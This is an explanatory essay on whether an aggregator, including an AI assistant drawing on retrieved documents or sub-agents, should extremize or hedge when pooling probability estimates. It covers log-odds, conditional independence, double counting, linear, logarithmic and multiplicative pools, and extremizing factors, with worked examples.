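# Should AI systems extremize or hedge when combining evidence from several sources?

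## The question and the basic terms

Statisticians, weather forecasters, economists and engineers have long had to combine several probability estimates into one. The person, formula or model that combines them is called the aggregator. An AI assistant is an aggregator when it has read four documents, or collected answers from three other models, and must state a single probability that a claim is true. The average of the sources' estimates is usually too cautious if they drew on separate evidence. If they all repeat one study or news story, an estimate more extreme than the average is overconfident.

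Neyman's *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024), a doctoral thesis on forming beliefs with limited information, illustrates the difficulty with a coin. Nobody knows the coin's bias, and every chance of heads between 0 and 1 is equally likely. Two observers have to give the probability that the coin will land heads when it is flipped tomorrow. Both start at 1/2. Each then watches one flip today, sees heads, and moves to 2/3. If they watched the same flip, the right combined answer is 2/3, because they saw only one flip between them. If they watched different flips, the coin has landed heads twice and the right answer is 3/4. Both cases produce the same two forecasts, so an aggregator who sees only the forecasts can't tell which answer is right.

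*Epistemic Sybil Resistance* (Bara 2026) describes a more realistic pair of cases. In the first, three analysts predict that a firm will default. One has examined the audited accounts, another has payment data from the firm's banks, and the third has interviewed its suppliers. In the second, three analysts make the same prediction with different, detailed arguments, but all three worked from a single credit-rating report. The vote count is the same in both cases, although the second team has far less evidence.

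### Odds, log-odds and Bayes' rule

The arithmetic is easier in odds than in probabilities. The odds of a claim are its probability divided by the probability that it is false, so 2/3 becomes 2:1 and 3/4 becomes 3:1. The prior is the probability before any of the evidence at issue comes in. The likelihood ratio measures the strength of a piece of evidence: how many times more often it turns up when the claim is true than when it is false. Bayes' rule connects them:

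new odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

*Aggregating Forecasts*, a set of lecture slides on prediction, applies the rule to an interest-rate decision. A student starts at 1:1 on whether the Federal Reserve will cut rates, then finds a statement by a Fed official worried about unemployment. The official makes such statements three times as often before a cut as at other times, so the odds become 3:1, or 75%. A bank's forecast that is equally strong evidence raises the odds to 9:1, or 90%. Suppose instead that three students each find one piece of evidence this strong and don't talk to each other. Each reports 75%. If they had shared their findings, and the findings were independent, they would have reached 27:1, or 96%.

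A probability depends on the prior as well as the evidence. In a medical example of Neyman's, a disease affects 0.1% of people, and a test comes up positive ten times as often for people who have it as for people who don't. A positive result moves the odds from 1:999 to 10:999, a probability of about 1%. This evidence is much stronger than the Fed official's statement, but the resulting probability is far lower. An aggregator who hears only "1%" or "75%" cannot tell how strong the evidence was without knowing the prior.

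Log-odds make the evidence visible. They are the natural logarithm of the odds, ln(p/(1−p)), and they turn the multiplication in Bayes' rule into addition:

new log-odds = prior log-odds + ln(likelihood ratio)

A probability of 1/2 has log-odds of 0. The observer who goes from 1/2 to 2/3 moves by ln 2, about 0.69. The student who goes from 50% to 75% moves by 1.10, and the patient moves by 2.30. Arbital's *Bayes' rule*, an online explainer, recommends the scale mainly because distances on it measure strength of evidence. A source's update is the distance between its log-odds and the prior log-odds. Much of the dispute over how to combine sources is about whether to average their updates, add them, or do something in between.

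### Independence once the truth is fixed

Adding all the updates is correct when the sources are conditionally independent, meaning that if you already knew the truth, learning one report would not help you predict another. Conditionally independent sources can still give related reports. Two good thermometers in one room give similar readings because both track the temperature. *Multi-Sensor Data Fusion*, a set of engineering course notes, points out that there would be little sense in combining two observations that really were unrelated.

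Suppose there is a 50% prior probability that a cold store has risen above freezing. Two thermometers are each right 80% of the time, whether or not it has. If their errors are independent, both show "above" in 64% of cases when the claim is true (0.8 × 0.8) and in 4% when it is false (0.2 × 0.2). Two "above" readings therefore have a likelihood ratio of 16:1 and raise the probability to 94%. The thermometers agree 68% of the time, compared with 50% if their readings were unrelated, and all of the extra agreement arises because both are measuring the same temperature.

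If both displays are wired to a single probe, they always match. Both show "above" in 80% of cases when the claim is true and in 20% when it is false, so the ratio is 4:1 and the probability is 80%, the same as with one thermometer. An aggregator who multiplied the two ratios would arrive at 94%. This mistake is double counting, which means treating repeated evidence as new. Shao, Rezaei and Kamali (2026), in *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion*, trace it to reports that share a source of error. Errors can also be partly shared. If Neyman's patient took five tests, and test B was more likely to give a false positive when test A had given one, treating the five as independent would make the probability too extreme.

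"The truth" here means the truth of the particular claim, which is why the answer for two different flips was 3/4 and not higher. Neyman also describes a coin whose chance of heads is either 1/3 or 2/3, with equal probability. If the claim is that the chance is 2/3, heads is twice as likely when the claim is true as when it is false, so an observer who sees heads goes from 1/2 to 2/3, just as before. Two observers who see heads on different flips together justify odds of 2 × 2 = 4:1, or a probability of 4/5. The odds multiply because the truth of this claim determines the coin's bias, and the flips are independent given the bias.

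With the first coin, the claim was about tomorrow's flip. Even somebody who knew tomorrow's result would remain unsure of the bias, and when the bias is unknown, each flip gives information about the others. In a lecture from MIT OpenCourseWare, a coin lands heads either 90% or 10% of the time, and after ten heads in a row the chance of an eleventh rises from 50% to nearly 90%. The effect is milder for Neyman's two observers. A second head today follows a first with probability 3/4 if tomorrow's flip will be heads, and 1/2 if it will be tails. The first head therefore multiplies the odds of heads tomorrow by 2 and the second by only 1.5, which brings them to 3:1. So the correct combined probability for two reports of 2/3 can be 2/3, 3/4 or 4/5.

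### Where AI systems meet the problem

Shao and colleagues list three settings where language models now combine evidence this way: retrieval, where a system looks up documents and answers from them; consensus among several AI agents; and an agent's memory, which holds notes from earlier work. In all three, several texts often come from one source. The same can happen with tool results, since a database query and a web search may both lead back to one original record.

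Suppose an assistant has to estimate whether a company will miss a debt payment. It finds five news articles, all rewritten from one agency story, and queries a database of company filings. It also asks two sub-agents, which are copies of a model that it has assigned parts of the task, and both read the same five articles. The assistant now has eight reports from only two origins, the agency story and the filings. It might notice this if it tracked each report's provenance, meaning the record of where the report came from and what it was derived from. The wording alone may not reveal the overlap, because the articles use different sentences and the sub-agents offer different arguments.

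Bara adds that an AI system can create the overlap itself. An orchestrating program can send one source to several agents, feed one agent's output into another, or put the same question repeatedly to one underlying model. It can have a document summarized, translated and critiqued, then treat the results as separate findings. A human reader with a panel of experts mostly has to take the connections among them as given, but an AI system can create a hundred new "experts" in a minute without making any new observations. Bara also points out that independent evidence can produce nearly identical reports, so a system that discards everything that looks like a repeat will lose some real corroboration.

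### Extremizing and hedging

To extremize is to move a pooled probability further from the prior. To hedge is to move it back towards the prior.

Both definitions use the prior as the reference point, so extremizing can move a probability toward 50% or past it, even though the word "extreme" suggests a move toward 0% or 100%. Suppose an event has a prior of 10%, and two sources with conditionally independent evidence each put it at 30%. Each source has multiplied the odds by almost 4, and applying both updates to the prior gives 62%. A rule that pushed probabilities away from 50% would have lowered the 30%, which is the wrong direction. The same applies to quantities other than probabilities. *Are You Smarter Than a Random Expert?* (Neyman and Roughgarden, 2021) gives an example in which three models forecast US growth of 3.5%, 1.5% and −1%, and the historical average is 3%. The forecasts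 average 1.3%, which is below the historical average, so extremizing means forecasting less than 1.3%.

How much an aggregator should extremize depends on how much the forecasters' information overlaps. Neyman and Roughgarden consider an aggregator who knows everything about the forecasters except whether their information is identical or fully independent. The aggregator should not extremize at all if the information is identical and should extremize a lot if it is independent, so any fixed amount is a compromise. The slides in *Aggregating Forecasts* call full independence "wildly optimistic" for human forecasters, who tend to read the same newspapers and run the same searches.

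Hedging here means moving a pooled estimate back towards the prior, whereas in ordinary speech it also covers vague wording and refusals to commit. An assistant that lowers its answer from 80% to 67% because two reports may share an origin still gives a definite number, which anyone can later check against what happened. "This may well be true" could mean either figure, and declining to answer gives no probability at all. Hedging can also move an estimate away from 50%. If the prior is 1% and the pooled estimate is 20%, a hedged answer might be 10%, while 35% would be further from the prior.

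### Judging the combined answer

An aggregator is well calibrated when its stated probabilities match how often events happen, so that about 70% of the claims it puts at 70% turn out true. The average of well-calibrated sources may not be well calibrated itself. In the example of the coin with two possible biases, each observer is perfectly calibrated. But when two observers watch different flips and both report 2/3, the claim is true 80% of the time, so an aggregator that reports their average of 2/3 is underconfident. Calibration is also not enough by itself, since someone who always states the prior is well calibrated but adds no information.

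Researchers therefore use scores that reward both calibration and informativeness. The Brier score is the mean squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the claim was true and 0 if it was false. Lower scores are better. The logarithmic score is the natural logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what happened. It is at most zero, and scores closer to zero are better. Under both scores, forecasters do best on average by stating the probability they believe.

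That property matters for this question. Neyman gives the example of a meteorologist who earns *p* if it rains and 1 − *p* if it stays dry, where *p* is the stated probability of rain. The meteorologist's best strategy is to say 100% whenever rain seems more likely than not. In an experiment that used this score, extremizing would seem to help in almost every case, whether or not the sources had separate evidence.

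The coin with two possible biases shows what each mistake costs. Both observers have reported 2/3, and the aggregator answers either 2/3 or 4/5.

| What the observers saw | Answer | How often the claim is true | Expected Brier score | Expected logarithmic score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same flip | 2/3 | 67% | 0.222 | −0.637 |
| Same flip | 4/5 | 67% | 0.240 | −0.685 |
| Different flips | 2/3 | 80% | 0.178 | −0.544 |
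| Different flips | 4/5 | 80% | 0.160 | −0.500 |

Double counting one flip raises the expected Brier score by 0.018, the same as ignoring a second flip. Under the logarithmic score, double counting is slightly worse, adding 0.049 to the expected loss against 0.044, and the difference grows with the number of reports. If five observers all report 2/3, adding their updates gives 97%. Answering 97% when they all watched one flip adds 0.55 to the expected logarithmic loss, while answering 2/3 when they watched five different flips adds 0.29. Double counting is worse because the logarithmic penalty has no upper limit. On a claim that turns out false, going from 99% to 99.99% doubles the logarithmic loss from 4.6 to 9.2 but barely changes the Brier score, which cannot exceed 1.

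## Rules for pooling probabilities

An aggregator can average the sources' probabilities, average their log-odds, or add their log-odds updates to the prior. If two sources report 80% and 99% and the prior is 50%, these rules give 89.5%, 95.2% and 99.7%, respectively. The choice of rule matters more than it seems from these percentages, because the chance that the claim is false is roughly one in 10 under the first rule, one in 21 under the second and one in 400 under the third.

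### The three pools

The linear pool is a weighted average of the probabilities:

pooled probability = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + … + wₙpₙ

The weights are not negative and add up to 1. With equal weights, 80% and 99% give 89.5%.

The logarithmic pool applies the same kind of average to the log-odds, written ℓ:

pooled log-odds = w₁ℓ₁ + w₂ℓ₂ + … + wₙℓₙ

A report of 80% has log-odds of 1.39 and a report of 99% has log-odds of 4.60. Their average is 2.99, which corresponds to a probability of 95.2%. Averaging log-odds with equal weights is the same as taking the geometric mean of the odds. Here the odds are 4:1 and 99:1, and the square root of 4 × 99 is 19.9, which gives pooled odds of 19.9:1.

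Many writers call this rule geometric pooling, because it can also be computed from the probabilities themselves, with one extra step. The geometric mean of 0.80 and 0.99 is 0.890. The geometric mean of the chances that the claim is false, 0.20 and 0.01, is 0.045. These add up to 0.935 rather than 1, so each must be divided by 0.935. This gives 0.952 and 0.048, the same result as the logarithmic pool. The two methods always agree, because the ratio of two geometric means is the geometric mean of the ratios, and dividing both means by the same total doesn't change their ratio. An aggregator who skips the division gets 89% by pooling the chances that the claim is true, but 95.5% by pooling the chances that it is false and subtracting from 1.

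The multiplicative pool adds every update to the prior log-odds, ℓ₀:

pooled log-odds = ℓ₀ + (ℓ₁ − ℓ₀) + (ℓ₂ − ℓ₀) + … + (ℓₙ − ℓ₀)

In odds, this means multiplying the reported odds together and dividing by the prior odds n − 1 times. A 50% prior has odds of 1:1, so the division changes nothing and the answer is 4 × 99 = 396:1, or 99.7%. If the prior were 90% (9:1), the answer would be 396 ÷ 9 = 44:1, or 97.8%. This is lower than the 99% report because the other source, which went from 90% to 80%, must have seen evidence against the claim. Neither of the two averages uses the prior.

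| Reports | Linear | Logarithmic | Multiplicative, prior 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% and 99% | 89.5% | 95.2% | 99.7% |
| 80% and 80% | 80% | 80% | 94.1% |
| 40% and 80% | 60% | 62.0% | 72.7% |
| 20% and 80% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 10% and 0.1% | 5.05% | 1.04% | 0.011% |

The two averages stay close until a report comes near 0% or 100%. When the reports are 20% and 80%, all three rules give 50%, because any rule that treats the sources alike and treats true and false alike must do so. Easwaran, Fenton-Glynn and colleagues (2016), in *Updating on the Credences of Others*, suspect that philosophers have relied too much on symmetric cases like this one and have come to think that giving two people equal weight has to mean averaging their probabilities.

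### Properties used to choose between them

Much of the theoretical work consists of choosing a property that a good rule should have and finding which rules have it. A natural candidate is unanimity, which means that if every source reports 80%, the pool should be 80%. Both averages satisfy this. The multiplicative pool, with a 50% prior, turns two reports of 80% into 94% and three into 98.5%. Unless the sources all report 0% or all report 100%, it leaves a unanimous report unchanged only when that report equals the prior.

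A pooling rule is externally Bayesian if it gives the same answer whether the aggregator pools the sources' reports and then updates on new information, or each source updates first and the aggregator pools the new reports. Suppose the sources at 80% and 99% both learn a fact that is four times as likely if the claim is false as if it is true. If the aggregator pools first, the logarithmic pool gives odds of 19.9:1, which fall to about 5:1, or 83%, after the update. If the sources update first, their odds fall to 1:1 and 24.75:1, and the geometric mean of those is also about 5:1. The linear pool gives 68% if the aggregator pools first and 73% if the sources update first.

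The logarithmic pool meets the condition because the new fact shifts every source's log-odds by the same amount, and an average whose weights add up to 1 shifts by that amount too. Dietrich and List (2014), in *Probabilistic Opinion Pooling*, trace the condition to Madansky (1964) and cite Genest (1984) for the theorem that logarithmic pools meet it. They also point out that if a rule fails the condition, someone who holds a relevant fact can steer the group's answer by choosing whether to release it before or after the pooling.

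The multiplicative pool fails this test when the prior stays fixed, because it counts the common fact once for each source. In the example, it gives 96% if the sources update before pooling and 99% if the pooled probability is updated afterwards. It passes a related test in which only one source learns the fact, since the result is the same whether that source updates before pooling or the whole group updates afterwards. Dietrich and List prove that only multiplicative pools always pass this second test. A logarithmic pool of two equally weighted sources fails it, because a fact that divides one source's odds by four divides the pooled odds by only two.

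An advantage of the linear pool is that merging some outcomes doesn't change the probabilities of the others. *Average probabilities, not log odds*, a forum post, describes three experts and three outcomes, exactly one of which must happen. Each expert gives 50% to a different outcome and 25% to each of the others. Averaging the probabilities gives every outcome one third. A logarithmic pool that treats each outcome as a separate yes-or-no question gives each 32.5%, for a total of only 97.4%. Pooling all three together and rescaling brings each back to one third, but the first outcome's probability then depends on whether the aggregator listed the other two separately or combined them as "something else".

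Under the linear pool, the pooled probability of an event depends only on the probabilities the sources gave that event. Dietrich and List report a theorem, due to Aczél and Wagner and to McConway, that when there are more than two possible outcomes, linear pools are the only rules with both this property and unanimity (if all sources give the same probabilities, the pool keeps them). The linear pool is convenient because an aggregator can take questions one at a time and the answers will be consistent with one another.

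Easwaran and colleagues think the property is too strong, and use a horse race to show why. Two spectators each give horse A a probability of one third. In one version, they also give B and C a third each. In the other, each has separate, strong evidence favoring B over C, and gives B almost two thirds and C almost nothing. Pooling the evidence in the second version should raise B's probability, and most of the increase has to come from A because C is already close to zero. The multiplicative pool lowers A to about 20%, while the linear pool leaves A at a third in both versions.

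The order of the reports can also matter. Averaging 30% with 50% gives 40%, and averaging that with 80% gives 60%. Another order can give 52.5%, and averaging all three at once gives 53.3%. An assistant that reads documents one by one and splits the difference each time will give the last document half of the weight. For a single claim, it can avoid this by keeping count of the sources. Pettigrew and Weisberg (2025), in *Jeffrey Pooling*, study a harder case, in which the sources address different but related claims. A voter reads a column about one candidate and then a column about a candidate for another seat, and after each one updates related opinions, such as whether the party will win a majority. Pettigrew and Weisberg consider rules that treat the two opinions symmetrically, combine 50% and 50% into 50%, never jump suddenly, and give a higher result when one opinion rises while the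 other stays at 50%. Of these, only the multiplicative pool with a 50% prior guarantees the same final opinions in either order. Under that rule, a voter at 40% who reads a columnist at 80% moves to 73%, whereas averaging would give 60%.

### Shared and private information

No rule has all of these properties. Dietrich and List argue that which ones to require depends on what the sources know. Suppose a panel has shared all its evidence, so that its members differ only in how they interpret it. If everybody still says 80%, nobody has further evidence that could justify a higher figure, so unanimity makes sense. External Bayesianity also makes sense, because any new fact reaches all the panelists. Dietrich and List recommend the logarithmic pool for this case.

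Both properties lose their appeal if the panelists have not talked and each has private evidence in addition to common background knowledge. Dietrich and List imagine climate experts who each start from a prior far below 90% and, based on private evidence, all assign 90% to the claim that greenhouse gas concentrations exceed a critical threshold. Their combined evidence supports a probability above 90%, and the multiplicative pool is the right rule.

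Their argument also explains why that rule divides by the prior. If nobody has learned anything, every source reports the prior, and the group should report it too. Multiplying n copies of the prior odds gives the prior odds to the power n, so the rule has to divide by the prior odds n − 1 times to recover them. Where the sources started from different priors, Dietrich and List suggest combining the priors with a logarithmic pool, because the priors rest on shared background, and then adding each source's update from its own prior. They accept the linear pool as a fair compromise between people's opinions but do not think it can be justified as a way to track the evidence.

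The argument for the logarithmic pool is the weaker part of this proposal, because other rules also satisfy unanimity and external Bayesianity. Dietrich and List concede that the further axioms needed to single out the logarithmic pool are technical and not compelling in themselves.

In Neyman's first coin example, the coin's bias could be anything from 0 to 1, and two observers each report a probability of 2/3. If they saw the same flip, the logarithmic pool correctly returns 2/3. If they saw different flips, their information is private and the correct answer is 3/4, but the multiplicative pool returns 4/5 because the flips aren't conditionally independent given tomorrow's result.

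The multiplicative pool does give 3/4 if the observers report their opinions about the bias. After seeing one head, each observer's probability for a bias of θ is proportional to θ. The product is proportional to θ², which makes the average chance of heads 3/4. This fits a result by Dietrich that *Updating on the evidence of others* (2024) builds on: for opinions about objective chance, multiplicative pooling in effect adds the other person's evidence to one's own. An aggregator may therefore do better to pool opinions about the underlying process and then calculate the forecast from the pooled opinion.

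### Agreement as evidence

Easwaran and colleagues arrive at the multiplicative pool by studying a different problem, how a person should change their probability after learning what others believe. They call it synergy when the new probability lies outside the range of everyone's original ones. Suppose two people watch a horse race and each is 80% sure that horse A won. Easwaran and colleagues say that both should become more than 80% sure after comparing notes. If your companion is more likely to report 80% when A won than when A lost, the report is evidence that A won, and it should raise your probability whether you started at 20% or at 80%.

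They also borrow a case from the philosopher Christensen. A doctor has worked out the dose of a drug and, after allowing for possible errors in the calculation, is 97% sure of it. An equally qualified colleague works it out independently and is 96% sure of the same dose. Either kind of average would lower the first doctor's confidence. The multiplicative pool raises it to 99.9%, because the dose is wrong only if both doctors have made a mistake.

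The size of the increase depends on an assumption about how people report. Easwaran and colleagues' version of the rule, which takes 50% as the prior, matches Bayes' rule if the chance that someone reports *q* is proportional to *q* when the claim is true and to 1 − *q* when it is false. With reports rounded to the nearest tenth, a source then says 80% 8 times out of 55 if the claim is true and 2 times out of 55 if it is false. The likelihood ratio is 4:1, as with the thermometers in the cold store, so two reports of 80% combine to give 94%. Under other assumptions, the two spectators' combined probability would still rise, but perhaps only to 85%.

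The pooled probability should not always rise above the individual reports, however. Easwaran and colleagues describe friends planning a beach day in Southern California, who all know that 80% of days there are sunny. A friend who reports 80% adds nothing to what the others already know. With 80% as the prior, two reports of 80% stay at 80%, and two reports of 70% combine to 58%. Arguing for synergy therefore requires judging what each source would have said without any evidence of its own.

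It also needs the sources to be independent, and they can stop being independent if they talk to each other. In another of their examples, one person is at 80% and two others are at 60%. Pooling all three gives 90%. But if the two at 60% compare notes first, each moves to 69%, and when the person at 80% then hears from both of them, that person moves to 95%. This is too high because it counts each 60% opinion twice, as if four people had held it instead of two.

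The jury is a more extreme case. If jurors are independent and each is right 80% of the time, a vote of 1,010 to 1,000 supports the verdict as strongly as a vote of 10 to 0, with odds of about a million to one. Easwaran and colleagues accept this as correct. But 2,010 such jurors would almost never split so evenly, so anyone who saw that vote should doubt the assumptions before trusting those odds.

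### Averaging probabilities or log-odds

An aggregator often knows too little about its sources to add their updates, so it needs a sensible default for averaging their probabilities. Forecasters have argued on internet forums about which average to use. Supporters of the logarithmic pool cite its external Bayesianity and its handling of strong evidence. If one source gives 10% and another gives 0.1%, the linear pool gives about 5% and the logarithmic pool about 1%. If the second source instead gives one in a trillion, the linear pool stays at about 5%, while the logarithmic pool falls to about one in three million. In the linear pool, a source that knows why an event can't happen can do little more than halve the other source's figure.

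Formal results also support alternatives to the arithmetic mean. *Combining Information from Multiple Forecasters* proves that an arithmetic mean with fixed positive weights on at least two different predictions distorts the forecasters' information and is underconfident. *Support for Geometric Pooling* compares arithmetic and geometric averages by whether pooling people's updated opinions can give the same result as updating on their evidence. It finds an advantage for the geometric average, even when people start from different priors.

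An example with four equally likely suspects illustrates the logarithmic pool's advantage. One detective has ruled out A and B, so C and D are at 50% each. Another has ruled out A and D, so B and C are at 50% each. The logarithmic pool puts C at 100%, which is what the combined evidence implies. The linear pool puts C at 50% and leaves B and D at 25% each, even though the first detective has ruled out B and the second has ruled out D. The logarithmic pool's result depends on evidence that rules suspects out completely. If both detectives had only found clues that favored C, it would average the strength of the clues when it should add them together.

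*Average probabilities, not log odds* argues for the linear pool, which averages probabilities, over the logarithmic pool, which averages log odds. Log odds have no upper or lower limit, so one unreliable source can move their average by any amount. If one engineer gives a dam a 10% chance of failing this year and another gives it one in a billion, the logarithmic pool is about one in 95,000. If the second engineer had said zero, the logarithmic pool would be zero regardless of the first engineer's estimate. The linear pool is about 5% in both cases. The post argues that probabilities are the right scale for decisions because expected costs are proportional to them. The first engineer may know what the second knows and still have good reason to say 10%, and people downstream of the dam should take that possibility seriously.

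One reader of the post replied with the example of a lottery. Nine people put the chance of winning at one in 100 million, and a tenth puts it at one in 10. The linear pool is about one in 100, which would make a cheap ticket seem like a very good investment, while the logarithmic pool is about one in 20 million. Another reader applied the same numbers to whether you will catch a virus containing a particular genetic sequence within a year. Nine people estimate the odds from the length of the sequence, but the tenth has looked it up and found it in every known variant of the virus that causes COVID-19, so the tenth estimate is the one to trust. A median or a trimmed average would ignore the tenth estimate in both cases, which would help in the lottery but do harm with the virus.

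The linear pool is clearly right when each forecast comes from a different model and exactly one of the models is correct. Suppose a drug has a 90% chance of approval if the regulator keeps its current rules and a 20% chance if it changes them, and both are equally likely. By the ordinary rules of probability, the chance of approval is 55%, which is what the linear pool gives. The logarithmic pool gives 60%. The weights here are the probabilities of the models, and each forecast assumes one model is correct, rather than reflecting one person's evidence about the claim.

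This also suggests that some of the linear pool's supposed faults are not always faults. Easwaran and colleagues describe two people who regard two coin tosses as independent. One thinks each coin has a 1/3 chance of landing heads, and the other thinks each has a 2/3 chance. Averaging their views gives each toss a 1/2 chance of heads, but once the first coin lands heads, the averaged view gives the second a 5/9 chance. Easwaran and colleagues count this as a defect, but 5/9 is correct if exactly one of these people is right about both coins. The first head makes the person who said 2/3 twice as likely as the other to be right, so the chance of a second head is 2/3 × 2/3 + 1/3 × 1/3 = 5/9.

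The failure of external Bayesianity has the same remedy. If the reports of 80% and 99% came from two rival models, a fact that counts against the claim also counts against the model that gave the claim the higher probability. The weights should shift from 50–50 to about 61–39 in favor of the model that said 80%. The weighted average of the updated reports is then 68%, the same result as pooling first and then updating, so the linear pool failed earlier only because its weights were fixed.

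The post's claim that averaging log-odds is never correct is too strong, as the detective example shows. One reader also simulated forecasters who checked the same developing story at different times, without knowing how late they were. The more extreme forecasts tended to come from people who looked later and knew more, and averaging log-odds beat averaging probabilities across a wide range of settings. The same reader reported that log-odds averages and medians also do better on single yes-or-no questions at Metaculus, a forecasting site. Tests on forecasting data have also included extremized pools, which give more extreme probabilities than either average.

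### What the probabilities leave out

All of these rules turn a list of probabilities into one probability, but the list may not contain enough information. For example, it leaves out the prior. *Average probabilities, not log odds* points out that two independent reports of 25% justify a probability of 10% if the prior was 50%, and 50% if the prior was 10%.

Pooling can go wrong even when the prior is known. Suppose a door opens only if two locks are both unlocked, and each lock is unlocked half the time, independently of the other. The prior probability that the door opens is 25%. Two inspectors each check a different lock, find it unlocked, and report a 50% chance that the door opens. Together they have established that it will open, so the right answer is 100%. The multiplicative pool gives 75%, and both averages give 50%. A rule that turned every pair of 50% reports into 100% would be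 right here but wrong in most other cases.

Dietrich and List conclude that no single approach fits every case. They note that their own proposal does not cover evidence shared by only some of the sources or private evidence that is correlated, both of which are common. Pettigrew and Weisberg also say that different circumstances call for different rules. Elkin and Pettigrew (2024), in *Opinion Pooling*, survey another option, imprecise probabilities, but it is of little use to an assistant that has to state one number.

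In principle, Bayes' rule settles every case. The aggregator treats the reports as evidence and estimates how likely this exact set of reports would be if the claim were true and if it were false, but few aggregators could do this. Easwaran and colleagues calculate that for two yes-or-no claims and two sources who report in multiples of 10%, a full model has more than 300,000 possibilities. They add that nobody has prior beliefs about the opinions of a person they have just met. Asking the sources for their evidence instead of their probabilities, when they can supply it, would avoid some of these difficulties.

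Easwaran and colleagues also suggest a simpler adjustment. If five sources are partly dependent and seem to provide about as much evidence as three independent ones, the aggregator can multiply each source's update by 3/5 before adding. The logarithmic pool would multiply each update by 1/5, and the multiplicative pool would count each in full. For five reports of 80% and a prior of 50%, the logarithmic pool gives 80%, the adjusted rule gives 98.5%, and the multiplicative pool gives 99.9%. The aggregator has to estimate the figure of three from knowledge of how the sources are related.

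## Extremizing and the argument for it

Multiplying each of five updates by 3/5 and adding them gives the same answer as averaging the five updates and multiplying the average by 3. The logarithmic pool, the multiplicative pool and the compromises between them all fit one formula of this kind:

pooled log-odds = prior log-odds + d × (mean log-odds − prior log-odds)

The part in brackets is the average update, and d is the extremizing factor. When d = 1, the prior cancels out, which leaves the logarithmic pool. When d = n, the number of sources, the formula adds the sum of the updates to the prior, which gives the multiplicative pool. When d is below 1, the formula hedges, and when d = 0, it ignores the sources and returns the prior.

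With a prior of 10% and two sources that each report 30%, the choice of d makes a large difference:

| d | Pooled probability |
|---|---|
| 0 | 10% |
| 0.5 | 18% |
| 1 | 30% |
| 1.5 | 46% |
| 2 | 62% |

### When adding the updates is correct

The argument for setting d equal to n has four premises:

1. Each source is calibrated on its own evidence, so its report is the probability that this evidence supports.
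2. All the sources start from one prior, which the aggregator knows.
3. Their evidence is conditionally independent.
4. No source has already allowed for what the others know.

Under the first two premises, each source's update accurately measures the strength of its evidence. The third makes it correct to add the updates, and the fourth ensures that each update reflects only that source's own evidence.

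The sum often lies outside the range of the reports. *Combining Information from Multiple Forecasters* shows that if forecasters use different information accurately, an aggregator that always stays strictly between the lowest and highest forecasts will in practice lose or distort some of that information.

The argument is valid, but each premise can fail, and the right d can then be almost anything. One premise is that the sources are calibrated. Suppose the prior is 50% and two sources each have independent evidence that supports 60%, but both exaggerate and report 80%. Each source's evidence has a likelihood ratio of 1.5, so together they justify odds of 2.25:1, or 69%. Adding the reported updates gives 94%, and even the average of 80% is too high. The right d is about 0.6, although the sources are fully independent. If the sources instead reported 60% on evidence that supported 80%, the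 right answer would be 94% and d would have to be almost 7. A factor fitted to past forecasts therefore partly measures how much the forecasters overstated or understated their evidence.

To illustrate the second premise, suppose two analysts both put the chance that a young company will fail this year at 50%. One started from 10%, the usual rate for such companies, and found evidence that multiplied the odds by nine. The other didn't know the usual rate, started from 50%, and found nothing. Only the first analyst has any evidence, so someone with a 10% prior should arrive at 50%. An aggregator who assumes that both started from 10% will mistake the second analyst's ignorance for equally strong evidence and arrive at 90%.

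The third premise usually fails because the sources' evidence overlaps, as with the two thermometer displays wired to one probe, where d should be 1. The degree of overlap largely determines the right d. But evidence can fail to be conditionally independent even without overlap. *Modeling Probability Forecasts via Information Diversity* (Satopää, Pemantle and Ungar, 2014) gives an abstract example, adapted here to a medical setting. Whether a drug works depends on two genes. Half of all patients carry each gene, and carrying one makes a patient no more likely to carry the other. One laboratory tests for the first gene and another for the second. Each finds its gene and reports a 60% chance that the drug will work, up from a prior of 50%.

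The drug might work for 80% of patients with both genes and 40% of everyone else, in which case the right answer is 80%. Or the genes might interfere with each other, so that the drug works for 80% of patients with exactly one gene, 40% of those with both, and none of those with neither. The right answer is then 40%, which is below the prior even though both reports are above it. Adding the updates gives 69% in both cases. The laboratories would also issue the same reports equally often in both cases, so even a long record of reports without outcomes would not help the aggregator tell which case is true.

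An example from *Robust Aggregation of Calibrated Forecasts* (2026), spread here over 90 days, shows that outcomes do help. One forecaster gives a 1/3 chance of rain on each of the first 60 days and 2/3 on each of the last 30. Another gives 2/3 on each of the first 30 days and 1/3 on each of the last 60. If both are perfectly calibrated, it must have rained on 20 of the first 30 days and 20 of the last 30. The first forecaster's 60 days at 1/3 must also include exactly 20 rainy days, all of which fell in the first 30. So it never rained in the middle 30 days, when both forecasters said 1/3. No finite d turns two reports of 1/3 into zero, but anyone who had kept a record of both forecasts and the weather could have seen the pattern.

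The fourth premise fails when sources talk to each other. Suppose the prior is 50% and one analyst reports 80%. A second analyst reads that report, adds independent evidence of the same strength, and reports 94%. That report already combines the evidence correctly, so adding both analysts' updates counts the first analyst's evidence twice and gives 98.5%. Double counting can also happen when sources adjust their reports in advance to help. If two analysts with independent evidence for 80% each expect the other to agree, and therefore each report 94%, adding their updates gives 99.6%.

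### Two reasons why averages are too timid

Most of the practical work on extremizing started from the simpler observation that averages of people's forecasts tend to be too close to 50%. Baron, Mellers and colleagues (2014) distinguish two causes of this in *Two Reasons to Make Aggregated Probability Forecasts More Extreme*.

The first is random error. Probabilities can't go above 100%, so an estimate that should be 95% has more room to be too low than too high. Near zero, estimates have more room to be too high. Suppose three judges have the same evidence, which supports 95%, or odds of 19:1. One judge gets the odds right, another states odds four times too high, and the third states odds four times too low. Their probabilities are 95%, 98.7% and 82.6%, which average 92.1%. The median is still 95%, and so is the logarithmic pool, because the errors cancel on the log-odds scale. Baron and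 colleagues say this problem doesn't affect the median or, arguably, the mean of the log-odds.

The second cause is that each judge allows for evidence they haven't seen. Someone who has seen a small part of the evidence should stay fairly close to the prior, because the rest might point the other way. When several judges with different evidence all lean in one direction, much of the evidence each of them hadn't seen agrees with their own, but none of them knew this when they made their estimates. This cause affects the mean, the median and the mean of the log-odds. Baron and colleagues point out that the median can, in principle, help to tell the causes apart. If the median also needs extremizing, random error on a bounded scale can't be the whole explanation.

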